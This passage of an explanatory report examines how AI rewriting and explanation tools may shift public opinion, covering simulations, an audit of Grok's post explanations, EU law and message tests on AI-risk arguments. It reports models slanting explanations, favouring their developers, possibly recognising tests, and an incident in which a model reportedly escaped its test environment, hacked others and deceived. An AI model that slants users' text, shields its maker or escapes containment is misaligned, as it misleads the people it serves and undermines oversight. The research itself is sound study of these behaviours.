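The multiplier can be below 1, which means the final shift is smaller than the one-off bias. With retention at 0.8, this happens when stubbornness is above about 0.44. Gentler edits have a larger multiplier but shift opinion less in total. If retention were 0.95, the multiplier would be 2.09, but the one-off bias would be only 0.0125, and the average would end at 0.476. The average can't move past the tool's neutral point, however long the process runs. A community that started at 0.9 would be above that point, so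 this tool would push its opinion down.

### Simulations on real networks

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on real networks of users from Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus, because the effect of real edits on a post's score isn't linear and some people have far more followers than others. The Twitter network has about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower links. They modeled the edits by fitting a curve to the scores of posts before and after gemma-3-12b-it rewrote them. Randomly chosen users passed every post through the tool, and the rest never used it. The researchers ran each simulation for 100 rounds with 20 different random starts.

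In the main simulation on abortion, 40% of users began in favour and 60% against, with an average stubbornness of 0.3. Without AI, average opinion stayed against abortion. It moved further in favour as the share of users with the tool increased. Across topics, a larger editing bias went with a larger long-run shift in opinion. On the Twitter and Google Plus networks, average opinion settled even though some users' opinions never did.

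The long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. This is the maximum across many combinations of stubbornness and starting opinion on abortion, with 60% of users editing their posts. The simple formula suggests that a ratio this large requires unusually low stubbornness. Its multiplier is always below (1 − λ)/λ, where λ is stubbornness, the weight people give their own starting opinion. This limit is 2.3 when λ is 0.3, and the multiplier can reach 8.9 only if λ is about 0.1 or less. The formula is only a rough guide to the simulations, which used curved edits and unequal influence. A ratio can also be large because the one-off bias is tiny, so 8.9 is a poor measure of how far opinion moved.

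The simulations used real data only for the connections and the edits. The researchers chose people's opinions, how stubborn they were and how many of them used the tool. The results show that amplification is possible on networks shaped like real ones, but they are not a forecast for any platform.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The table applies the formula to variations on the worked example. Where only some people use the tool, the one-off bias is an average over the whole population, and the calculation assumes that users have the same opinions and influence as everyone else.

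| Change to the example | One-off bias | Multiplier | Average settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.050 | 1.59 | 0.530 |
| Stubbornness of 0.6 | 0.050 | 0.59 | 0.479 |
| 60% of people use the tool | 0.030 | 1.82 | 0.505 |
| 10% of people use the tool | 0.005 | 2.23 | 0.461 |
| Readers mentally undo half of each edit | 0.025 | 1.89 | 0.497 |
| Two equally popular tools, with neutral points of 0.7 and 0.2 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.450 |

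The model's least realistic assumption is probably that people use the tool constantly. LinkedIn offered this kind of tool, and its chief executive, Ryan Roslansky, said it was "not as popular as I thought it would be" (Ha, 2025, *LinkedIn CEO says AI writing assistant is not as popular as expected*). Tsirtsis and colleagues tested a version of the model in which people use the tool less as their opinions become stronger. Surprisingly, this moved average opinion further toward the tool's bias. The paper doesn't explain the result, but edits to strongly opinionated posts may have been limiting the shift. The same version also let people become less stubborn as others disagreed with them more. This reduced the shift, although lower stubbornness increased it in the main simulations.

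The model also assumes that readers take an edited post as its author's own opinion, though many may not. Roslansky mentioned the backlash people can face for posts that are too obviously AI-generated, and a reader who suspects a machine wrote the enthusiasm may discount it. But the model also leaves out any effect of an edit on the author. In the autocomplete experiments, writers' own opinions moved towards the tool's side, which would add to the shift.

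A third assumption is that the bias never changes. Companies replace their AI models every few months, and a new one may have a different bias. It is unknown whether that is often enough to matter, because a round in the network model doesn't correspond to any number of days. People in the network model never forget their starting opinions, so removing the tool eventually returns everyone to the opinions they would have held without it. In the worked example, the remaining shift would shrink by 30% each round. Real people may instead come to regard the new opinion as their own, and then the shift would last.

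Competition between tools could cancel out their biases, as in the last row of the table, but only if the tools are biased in different directions. The nine models in the editing test were biased in broadly similar directions.

Summaries of this research have dropped some of its caution. The team's own account, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), says the simulations show how small changes "could accumulate across millions of interactions". *AI-Driven Social Media Platforms Systematically Bias Public Opinion* (OECD, 2026), an incident monitor entry labelled "AI generated", presents this simulated possibility as something that has happened, saying that the biases "accumulate through millions of interactions, shaping public opinion".

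### The audit of "Explain this post"

A platform can also offer AI explanations of posts, which may change what readers take from a post even though the author's words stay on the screen. On X, formerly Twitter, users can press a button marked "Explain this post" to get a few lines of background from Grok, xAI's AI model.

Tsirtsis and colleagues rebuilt this feature from the company's published instructions. They took 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts from 2016 that were still online, each from a different account, and asked Grok to explain each post five times. Every answer had three bullet points with one claim each, which gave 1,170 claims in total. Another model, gpt-5.4, classified each claim as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

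When the post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's side, 10% opposed it and the rest were neutral. When the post was pro-life, more than half supported its side and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated answers about the same post, the researchers estimated that claims supported the post's side 24 percentage points more often when the post was pro-life (95% interval 9 to 38) and opposed it 4 points less often (interval 1 to 8).

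To find the cause, the researchers removed the four guidelines in Grok's instructions one at a time. The bias came from the guideline to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. ("Based" is internet slang for outspoken and not caring who disapproves.) Including this guideline widened the gap in support by 20 points and the gap in opposition by 5. Without it, neither gap was distinguishable from zero, though a test with only 78 posts could have missed a small bias.

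This comparison is the strongest part of the audit because it used the same posts with and without the guideline. Pro-life posts might have made more claims that Grok could back up with statistics, for example, but that can't explain why the gap in support almost disappeared when the researchers removed the guideline. They removed it whole, so the test can't show which words were responsible. Their press summary quotes only the part about mainstream narratives, but the word "based" could have had as much effect.

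The audit measured which side a claim helped, not whether it was true. One example of a pro-choice claim given to gpt-5.4 compares the risks of dying from abortion and from childbirth, which could be accurate and still favour one side. An explanation containing only true statements can mislead if it draws them unevenly from the two sides.

Grok also supported posts on both sides of the question more often than it opposed them, so readers who want context for a post they already agree with will tend to get more reasons to agree. In the network model, this would push the two sides apart as well as move the average opinion.

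The result covers one topic, old posts and one version of Grok (grok-4-1-fast-reasoning), which the researchers tested through xAI's developer interface rather than on X. It doesn't show that anyone at X wanted a pro-life bias. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, and whoever wrote it may not have foreseen the effect. For a regulator, an unintended bias is as worrying as a deliberate one, because the company has no reason to look for it. The bias was also easy to reduce, since deleting one sentence removed most of the gap.

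### LinkedIn removes its rewriting button

Engadget's *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool* reports that LinkedIn removed its feature for rewriting users' posts at the end of July 2026, although it had once promoted the feature on every post. The feature had been in use for more than two years and was the most prominent rewriting tool on a social platform.

*LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that LinkedIn removed the tool as part of a campaign against low-quality AI content; opinion bias was not the stated reason. The campaign also lets users flag posts that seem to rely too heavily on AI. LinkedIn replaced the tool with a proofreader meant to correct posts without changing the user's voice. Proofreading is a narrower task, and plain grammar requests moved the student essays much less than rewriting did. But nobody has published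 a test of the new tool, or of whether the old one was biased. Tsirtsis and colleagues imitated the old tool's task using their own instructions and other models.

With the button removed, people can still paste in text from a chatbot. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an analysis by Pangram, a maker of AI-text detection software, that flagged 40% of long LinkedIn posts and 30% of short ones as fully AI-generated. If those figures are roughly right, much of the AI text on LinkedIn could now come from tools that LinkedIn doesn't choose and can't inspect.

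### What EU law covers

Tsirtsis and colleagues, including the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, argue that a tool that biases its users' posts is legal in the European Union. They examine the AI Act, which regulates AI systems and the companies that provide or use them, and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and places extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

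Their reading of the AI Act is that each relevant rule narrowly misses the problem:

- Companies that provide general-purpose models must document how they tested them, but it is unclear whether they have to test for this kind of bias.
- Providers of the largest models must also reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal or false content at scale. A slanted edit probably doesn't qualify.
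- Strict rules apply to AI systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. A button that improves posts has no such purpose, whatever its effects.
- Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must say so, but not if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The last exemption relies on human review, as does the argument that a rewrite becomes the author's own once the author approves it. In experiments, people who approved AI-assisted text often failed to notice its slant, so review may protect readers less than lawmakers assumed.

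The paper describes the AI Act as not yet in force, but the Act entered into force in 2024 and applies in stages. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, the Act's transparency rules and the EU AI Office's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation postponed most duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. So even if someone proved that a writing tool belonged in the election category, those duties would not bind its provider until then.

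The paper mentions the rule most relevant to rewriting, Article 50(2), only in a footnote. The rule requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives the starting date as 2 December 2026 instead of August, but the duty now applies whichever date is correct. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes an exception for systems that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input.

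The exception depends on whether an edit preserves meaning, which researchers have found hard to determine. The European Commission explained the rule in July in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The law firm Stephenson Harwood summarises the guidelines as exempting editing that "does not change substance or meaning". Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, gives the example of correcting spelling and grammar. On that reading, a tool that turned a post against gun control into one in favour could not claim the exception, even if its provider called it an editing assistant. The law may therefore apply to rewriting tools a little more broadly than Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest.

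A mark shows only that AI produced the text, not whether the meaning changed or in which direction. A provider that can't reliably tell a faithful edit from an unfaithful one has an incentive to mark everything. Readers would then learn little from the mark, because a corrected comma and a reversed opinion would both carry it. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude marks text it has only proofread, which the Act exempts, while an article written entirely by AI can appear without a visible label.

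The Digital Services Act looks more promising because it requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that judges would count biased edits as such a risk, partly because disinformation has to be false or misleading. But the Act lists harm to civic discourse separately from illegal content, and it covers foreseeable effects as well as actual ones. A platform could therefore have to examine a biased writing tool before anyone had proved that it changed public opinion, though no court has ruled on this.

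According to the paper, it is "not clear" how judges would rule, but the University of Oxford's press release has a firmer title, *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*.

The lawyer Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU's AI Act already overregulates and overburdens high-risk systems, and that this year's amendments mostly provided more time. Raposo isn't responding to the research on rewriting, and the two complaints are compatible because a law can burden a hospital's diagnostic software too heavily and still fail to usefully regulate a rewriting button that changes what people appear to believe.

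Enforcement is also a problem. Tsirtsis and colleagues point out that large technology companies oppose the EU's digital laws and have been withdrawing from voluntary commitments on disinformation. But they also cite a €120 million fine on X in 2025 for breaching the Digital Services Act, which shows that the Commission is sometimes willing to act.

The Act's most useful provision here may be the one giving approved researchers access to the largest platforms' data to study systemic risks. A platform with a rewriting tool could hold users' drafts, the tool's rewrites and the published posts. With these, researchers could measure how often people use the tool, how much it changes their posts and how many of those changes they reject, rather than assume these values in a simulation.

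## Surveys and message tests on arguments about AI risk

In *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, Hendrix (2026) gathers five national polls in which 55% to 77% of American adults said that AI is moving too fast or should slow down, though each pollster worded the question differently. Their concerns differ. One is existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently powerless, and worry about it has become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of American liberals are concerned, up from 42% in 2023, compared with 44% of conservatives, nearly unchanged from 45%.

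People who want stricter rules for AI can cite several dangers, and researchers and campaigners have tested which arguments work best. A rewriting tool could apply the results to anyone's text. It matters to the author whether this would change only the presentation or also the claim.

### Wording and content

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* comes closest to testing delivery alone. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) edited published articles about language models and recommendation systems so that one version of each described AI in human terms and the other avoided them. For example, one version included the claim that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

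The 718 people who read one of these versions answered questions before and after reading it, on topics such as job losses, human control and AI's effect on society. With both technologies pooled, there was evidence on 12 of the 13 measures that the wording made little or no difference, and the result on the other was inconclusive.

Some of the edits changed the content of the argument as well as its wording. For example, one version described recommendation systems as influencing what people buy, while the other described companies as using those systems to influence what people buy. Even making companies responsible in the text did not noticeably change how much responsibility readers assigned to developers.

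Another 97 people read unedited excerpts about catastrophic risks. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The second result is less reliable, because the questions about testing differed before and after. Surprisingly, it was unclear whether these readers became more worried about humans losing control. Still, what a text said seems to have mattered more than whether it described AI in human terms, so a tool allowed to change only an author's wording might do little to make an argument more persuasive.

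### Objections and numbers

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, ran four polls of about 570 Americans in total, which it describes in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024). Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one of eleven short arguments and gave a second estimate.

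When the arguments came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. If the people who changed their estimates were equally likely to raise or lower them, a split that uneven would occur about once in 80 tries. In the main poll, which had 500 participants and no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Chance could plausibly explain a gap that small. The comparison between polls is also rough, because AI Impacts did not randomly assign people to see counterarguments.

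A tool that applied this result would delete the objections from an author's text. If the author had accepted an objection, this would remove one of the author's own claims. Deleting an objection that the author had only reported would leave those claims intact, but readers would have less information for judging them.

The alternative is to answer the objections, which is roughly what happened at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of Harvard then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event. Of these, 29 raised their estimates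 of existential risk, 6 lowered them and 54 didn't change them.

The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who knew little about the subject moved most. Nine of the 15 raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk on human extinction, and the comparison includes only half of the roughly 180 people there. Soares was also reporting on the effect of his own talk. So the survey shows that the argument, stated without softening and with objections answered, can change the views of interested newcomers, but it provides little evidence about people who would never have attended.

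Numbers raise a problem similar to the one objections raise. The least effective argument in the AI Impacts polls cited expert opinion and gave 5% as an example of experts' estimates of the chance of extinction. Participants' own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. One commenter suggests that people moved towards the experts' lower figure. If so, the "about 10 percent" in the first section's invented argument could reassure a reader who started at 24%. A tool used to alarm that reader would cut the number and keep a phrase such as "a serious chance", which would drop one of the author's commitments.

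Some of the changes in people's estimates came from the answer format, not the arguments. People changed their estimates more often when they used a slider, perhaps because it is hard to return a slider to the same spot. They gave lower estimates when they chose from buttons, which included options for less than 1% and for 1–5%. A developer who tuned a tool on such data would partly be tuning it to the answer format.

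People's ratings of an argument were also a poor guide to whether it would persuade them. As a control, AI Impacts included an "argument" for existential risk that said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate of the risk from 26% to zero.

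### Extinction, jobs and children

Campaigners usually want people to act as well as change their estimates of risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and chose the ones that would make them most and least likely to do something such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health came next, and existential risk came last. The theme of a message mattered more than its tactic, such as telling a story or citing a consensus.

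This method ranks messages against one another, so it can't show whether any of them would lead someone to act or whether the lowest-scoring ones would put people off. It also relies on people to judge what would move them, and the music argument gives some reason to doubt that judgment. The paper's abstract says that existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but in the results it ranked fourth of the six themes among 18- to 24-year-olds and second from last in some other groups.

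*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a technology founder's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports on a British trial that measured action more directly. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, extinction scored 14. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The Lab had earlier sought funding for such experiments in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, which promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could "use immediately".

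Messages about extinction did poorly in both tests, but different themes did best. Job losses came first in the American test but scored only 58 in the British one. The American test included no messages on the environment, so the top theme depends partly on which themes the researchers include.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction performs poorly because people are reluctant to think about death, have a poor grasp of exponential growth and lack personal experience to compare it with. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations on AI. They also write that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60%, while the forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that it fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Both cite the Seismic Foundation, where two of the paper's authors work. Neither account fits the rise among American liberals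 that YouGov reports.

### An incident that made catastrophe plausible

In July and August 2026, the opinion research firm Engagious ran dial tests in focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message while they listen to it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) doesn't give the number of participants or their scores. It also doesn't name whoever commissioned or paid for the work, which matters because the document advises on how to win support for safety rules.

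The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as a reason to take catastrophe seriously. It convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. Between the two rounds, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the document, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. The second script replaced the warnings with this story. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants stopped seeing talk of future dangers as fearmongering.

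Replacing the warnings with the incident gave listeners a new reason to believe the same conclusion. A tool that did this without being asked would be changing the author's evidence. The better reception can't be attributed to the incident alone, because the second script also explicitly compared AI risk to Hollywood science fiction, which gave people something familiar to picture.

Another revision changed the claim itself. "AI is making people dumber" did badly in the first round because AI users didn't think it was making them dumber. Engagious replaced it with "AI is dehumanizing", which did much better. The two claims are about different harms, so evidence for one may not support the other.

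### Swapping one danger for another

Advice to talk about jobs or children instead of extinction is advice to make a different argument. Suppose the author of the first section's example, who leans towards a pause because of a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, asks a tool for a more persuasive version. The tool could write this (also invented):

> AI is already taking entry-level jobs, and lonely teenagers are confiding in chatbots instead of their parents. Companies are racing ahead anyway. Governments should agree on an international pause on training larger models.

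As with moral reframing, the rewrite keeps the conclusion but changes the reason for it, and it makes the author sound more certain. Each sentence about present harms might be true, but the rewrite omits the danger, its probability and the evidence from safety tests. Someone who believes that AI will never threaten humanity could endorse the new version.

These message tests show why this swap would help a tool told only to persuade, and nothing in that instruction would lead the tool to mention it. None of the tests involved a rewriting tool, so they don't show how often one would make the swap.

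The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that some videos backed by AI safety groups already cover how fast AI is improving or how existing systems have behaved unexpectedly, instead of the direst forecasts. One of these groups, the Future of Life Institute, has funded 30 projects to make such content. Its newer allies, including labour unions and a conservative think tank, don't necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears.

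### The campaigners' reply

Campaigners can answer that nobody has to give every reason they have, and that it is honest to emphasize a true, more immediate concern. A person can fear both extinction and mass unemployment, and a parent at a school meeting has good reason to start with children. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says that catastrophic risk is important and that people should keep working on it, and argues only that the risk makes a poor opening for a mass campaign.

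The approach also lets people cooperate without agreeing. One commenter on the post thinks the arguments that AI poses an extinction risk are wrong and would not join a movement based only on them, but would join one about AI's current harms. Such a person could march with allies who fear extinction, knowing what those allies believe, without any deception.

This reply is persuasive when campaigners share the nearer concern and talk openly about the other one, but less so for one technique that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend. They explain that people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example, so the suicide of a teenager who had used a chatbot may make such deaths seem more common than they are. They then recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". Even if every detail of such a story is accurate, a campaigner who expects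 it to make the harm seem more common than it is, and doesn't correct that impression, isn't being fully honest.

The reply also depends on the speaker having chosen the argument. A campaigner who leads with jobs knows what they have left out and can explain it to anyone who asks, but an author whose tool swapped in the jobs argument may have no opinion about jobs.

### Whether the support carries over

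The main objection to the campaigners is the practical one that support won for one reason may not extend to policies that rest on another. The table shows how far each reason supports five possible policies, based on an analysis of the arguments rather than a survey.

| Policy | Reason: extinction | Reason: jobs | Reason: children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety tests before release | Strong support | Little | Strong, if the tests cover harm to children |
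| Age limits on companion chatbots | None | None | Strong |
| Pay and retraining for displaced workers | None | Strong | Little |
| International pause on training larger models | Strong | Some, if larger models would replace more workers | Little, since existing models already do the harm |
| Limits on models that companies use only internally | Strong | Little | None; children never use them |

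A government could respond to a campaign about children by setting age limits and to a campaign about jobs by offering retraining. This would give most of the new supporters what they asked for, but do almost nothing for those who fear extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that campaigns could stall at age restrictions or symbolic bans, and say that any wider benefit depends on campaigners deliberately tying each harm to broader rules.

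They hope that safety testing, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection might begin as a response to chatbots that harm teenagers and later apply to more dangerous systems. The forum post cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. The death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful content on Instagram, helped bring about the law, which went well beyond her case and which ministers keep extending. But extending that law to more kinds of online harm is a smaller step than extending rules for harmful chatbots to models that nobody can control. The post itself calls the link to rules for the most advanced AI "unproven".

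In Engagious's first round of focus groups, participants backed six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The proposals listed in its summary include government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for crises. If that result holds in a larger and properly reported survey, campaigners could win these rules without convincing anyone of the risk of extinction. The list doesn't include a pause, which would cost far more and is harder to justify by present harms.

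### Adding a concern without dropping the other

Campaigners may not need to choose between arguing about current harms and arguing about extinction. Engagious recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moving to the Hugging Face incident, and only then raising catastrophe and proposing rules. This order keeps the extinction argument but puts it later, so an author who holds all of these concerns would mostly be changing how they present them.

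One possible drawback of keeping both is that talk of extinction might draw attention away from present harms, as some critics of the AI safety movement have long argued. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK. Participants read either no news or the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits.

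Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the two experiments that measured it. In the second experiment, the same headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests, but the third and largest experiment found no such drop. Throughout, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

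The title is therefore slightly stronger than the results, which show no consistent distraction. People could also report worry about every risk at once, whereas the critics are concerned about how journalists and legislators spend their limited time, which the experiments did not measure.

Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ between groups. Belem and colleagues later found that rewriting scientific findings in that style often changed how certain they sounded. If ChatGPT made the claims about extinction sound more certain than the originals, some of the measured effect came from the rewriting.

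Based on these experiments, an author who keeps a warning about extinction probably won't make readers care less about jobs or children. Nobody has yet tested whether dropping extinction from a text that also raises one of these other concerns affects whether readers sign a petition or write to anyone. In the meantime, a tool could ask the author, "Readers tend to respond more to arguments about jobs. Is that one of your reasons, and do you want to keep the one you gave?"

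## How AI systems restate arguments about AI

Someone who asks ChatGPT to improve a case for pausing AI development is using the product of a company that a pause would restrict. A human editor employed by that company would have a conflict of interest. OpenAI could benefit from a weaker argument, even if nobody there wanted the model to weaken it. A model might favour its developer, favour AI in general because its training text is favourable to AI, or favour whichever side of a question it would choose itself. Researchers have found signs of each tendency, but mostly in tasks other than rewriting.

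### Twenty arguments for abandoning AI

Liu and colleagues had models write arguments from an assigned stance and then identify the stance. One of the 112 propositions was "The use of AI should be abandoned". To separate errors in writing from errors in reading, the researchers gave nine people 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about this proposition, 20 for each of the five stances. Each person read all 100 in a different random order, without AI help and without knowing the assigned stances, which took about four hours. The researchers used the label that most of the readers chose as the human verdict.

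All 20 arguments that GPT-5.4 wrote from the "agree" stance came out as "disagree". The table counts both kinds of error, out of 20 arguments per stance.

| GPT-5.4 was told to express | Writing error: human verdict differs from the assigned stance | Reading error: GPT-5.4's label differs from the human verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 0 | 0 |
| Agree | 20 | 19 |
| Neutral | 5 | 13 |
| Disagree | 0 | 20 |
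| Disagree strongly | 1 | 1 |

GPT-5.4 misread only the strength of the arguments for "disagree", but the argument for "agree" already supported the opposite position before GPT-5.4 read it. The published example begins, "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully", and then recommends rules on privacy and bias. Someone who mildly favoured giving up AI would be arguing against their own view if they published this text.

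### Whether self-interest explains the reversal

The first row of the table is evidence against interpreting this result as a model defending AI. When told to agree strongly that AI should be abandoned, GPT-5.4 did so 20 times out of 20, and a model that defended AI would have been most likely to resist that instruction. This doesn't rule out a weaker preference that shows only when the instruction leaves room for it, and "agree" leaves more room than "agree strongly".

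A single proposition about AI can't show whether the topic caused the reversals without other topics to compare it with. If GPT-5.4 also reversed mild agreement that people should abandon pesticides or nuclear power, the cause would have little to do with AI. Across all 112 propositions in the main test, it reversed 7.6% of "agree" arguments, counting errors in both writing and reading. That is equivalent to reversing every such argument on eight or nine propositions, so the one about AI can't account for most of the reversals.

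Confusion over negation alone explains the pattern no better than self-interest does. The proposition uses the negative word "abandoned," so agreeing with it means opposing AI, and models sometimes lose track of such reversals. But when instructed to agree strongly with the same proposition, GPT-5.4 did so correctly every time.

A more likely cause is that mild agreement with an absolute proposal is hard to express. Someone who mildly agrees that the world should abandon AI might want to phase it out slowly, or might think the case for abandoning it is only slightly better than the case against. GPT-5.4 seems to have ended up with the moderate-sounding position that the world should keep AI and regulate it, which rejects the proposal.

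A positive tone could also contribute. Huber and Niklaus note that text from language models tends to be more positive than text by people, and warn that this could turn an argument against something into an argument for it, though they did not test this. If it happens, it would affect warnings about any subject, including AI.

### Favouring the company that made the model

A better way to check whether a model favours its maker's interests is to compare how it treats its maker with how it treats other companies. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. They had 21 models, three from each company, discuss the stories in response to 25 kinds of prompt, such as a request for context or for advice on dealing with the company. Other models then scored how favourable each reply was, without being told which model had written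 it.

The analysis measures how much more favourably a model treats its own maker, after adjusting for how bad each story is and how favourable the model is in general. On a scale from 0 (no extra favour) to 1 (the most possible), xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The researchers found no such favouritism in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. They registered the main test in advance, so they could not have picked these results out of many analyses.

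The effects are small. OpenAI's effect is about 0.14 points on the judges' five-point scale, too small to notice in a single reply. Some replies were less subtle. In one of the most extreme, GPT-5.5 responded to a blog post about an OpenAI model that had invented grades for applicants to medical training. It advised, "Don't make this an OpenAI scandal". GPT-5.5 had been instructed to take a single position without hedging, which encourages bluntness, but it had not been asked to defend anyone.

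Finke and Casper can't say why this happens. A company might train a model to protect the company's reputation, either deliberately or by accident, for example by using documents written by its own staff. They also consider whether a model could develop the habit without either. At all four companies whose models showed an effect, the newest model showed the least favouritism. This may mean that the problem is shrinking, or that newer models more often recognise a test. In at least 23 replies, two Claude models suggested that a story might be fabricated or a test.

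A company's interest in weakening warnings about AI is less clear than its interest in playing down a scandal. A pause in AI development would hurt its sales, but talk of dangerously powerful models can make its products sound impressive, and the heads of several leading AI companies have warned of catastrophe. A model biased toward its developer's interests might therefore soften an argument for a pause but leave unchanged an argument that AI is powerful and dangerous.

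In *Value Leakage* (2026), tagging a model's maker in the prompt had mixed effects on forecasts about AI. Models estimated the chance that, by 2035, language models will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2% higher when the prompt tagged its maker, Anthropic, than when it tagged another company. Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 3.9% lower when the prompt tagged Google, so any bias was against its maker.

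### Favouring AI as a subject

Models could also favour AI regardless of who made it. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus tested 11 models in three experiments for *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). In the first, they asked the models for the five best options in investment, study, careers or startups. AI appeared on 75% of the lists, usually in first place. This doesn't establish a bias, because nobody knows how often AI belongs on such a list, and the questions were about what was best or most promising at the moment.

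In the salary experiment, the researchers compared models' estimates with US government records of 2,004 jobs, half of them in AI. They matched the two halves on occupation, state, industry and wage level. On average, models overestimated the salaries of AI jobs by 11.0% and of the others by 3.5%. For 495 matched pairs, the researchers then changed only the job title. The AI title raised the estimated salary by 10.2%. AI jobs in these pairs did pay more, but only by 2.7%, so the models exaggerated a real difference.

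In the third experiment, models estimated how many degrees and other qualifications US college programmes had awarded. They overestimated the figures for AI programmes by about 28% more than those for similar programmes in other areas of computing (95% interval 13% to 46%). The comparison with other computing programmes makes general enthusiasm for technology a less likely explanation. All 11 models erred in AI's favour in both the salary and the degree experiments.

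It is unclear which side of the debate about AI risk this would help. Inflated salaries make AI look more important but not safer, so the same tendency might strengthen a claim that AI will cure diseases or that it will take everyone's job. Trabelsi and colleagues cite a more relevant 2025 study by Bojic and colleagues, in which language models expressed more positive attitudes to AGI than people did. But attitudes expressed in a survey may not carry over to other tasks.

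Language models can rate human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms and still favor algorithms when choosing between the two. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked eight models how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, from flying a plane to recommending music. Every model gave the human experts higher ratings on average. The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the correct answers, and asked which one they would bet $100 on. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. In 35 of the 48 combinations of model and task, the model was significantly better at picking the stronger predictor when it was the algorithm. Models often bet on the algorithm even when the human had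 done better.

Those models date from 2024. When Bo and colleagues repeated the work in January 2026 with GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Llama 4 and smaller versions of them, the models now rated the algorithm above the expert more often than not, although the average gap in ratings was close to zero. They were also much better at betting on the stronger predictor, and their remaining tilt towards algorithms could no longer be clearly distinguished from chance. Findings about how models regard AI can evidently go out of date within two years. They are also weak evidence of how models edit, since the models that spoke well of atheism still edited posts against it.

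### Faithful advocates and slanted advisers

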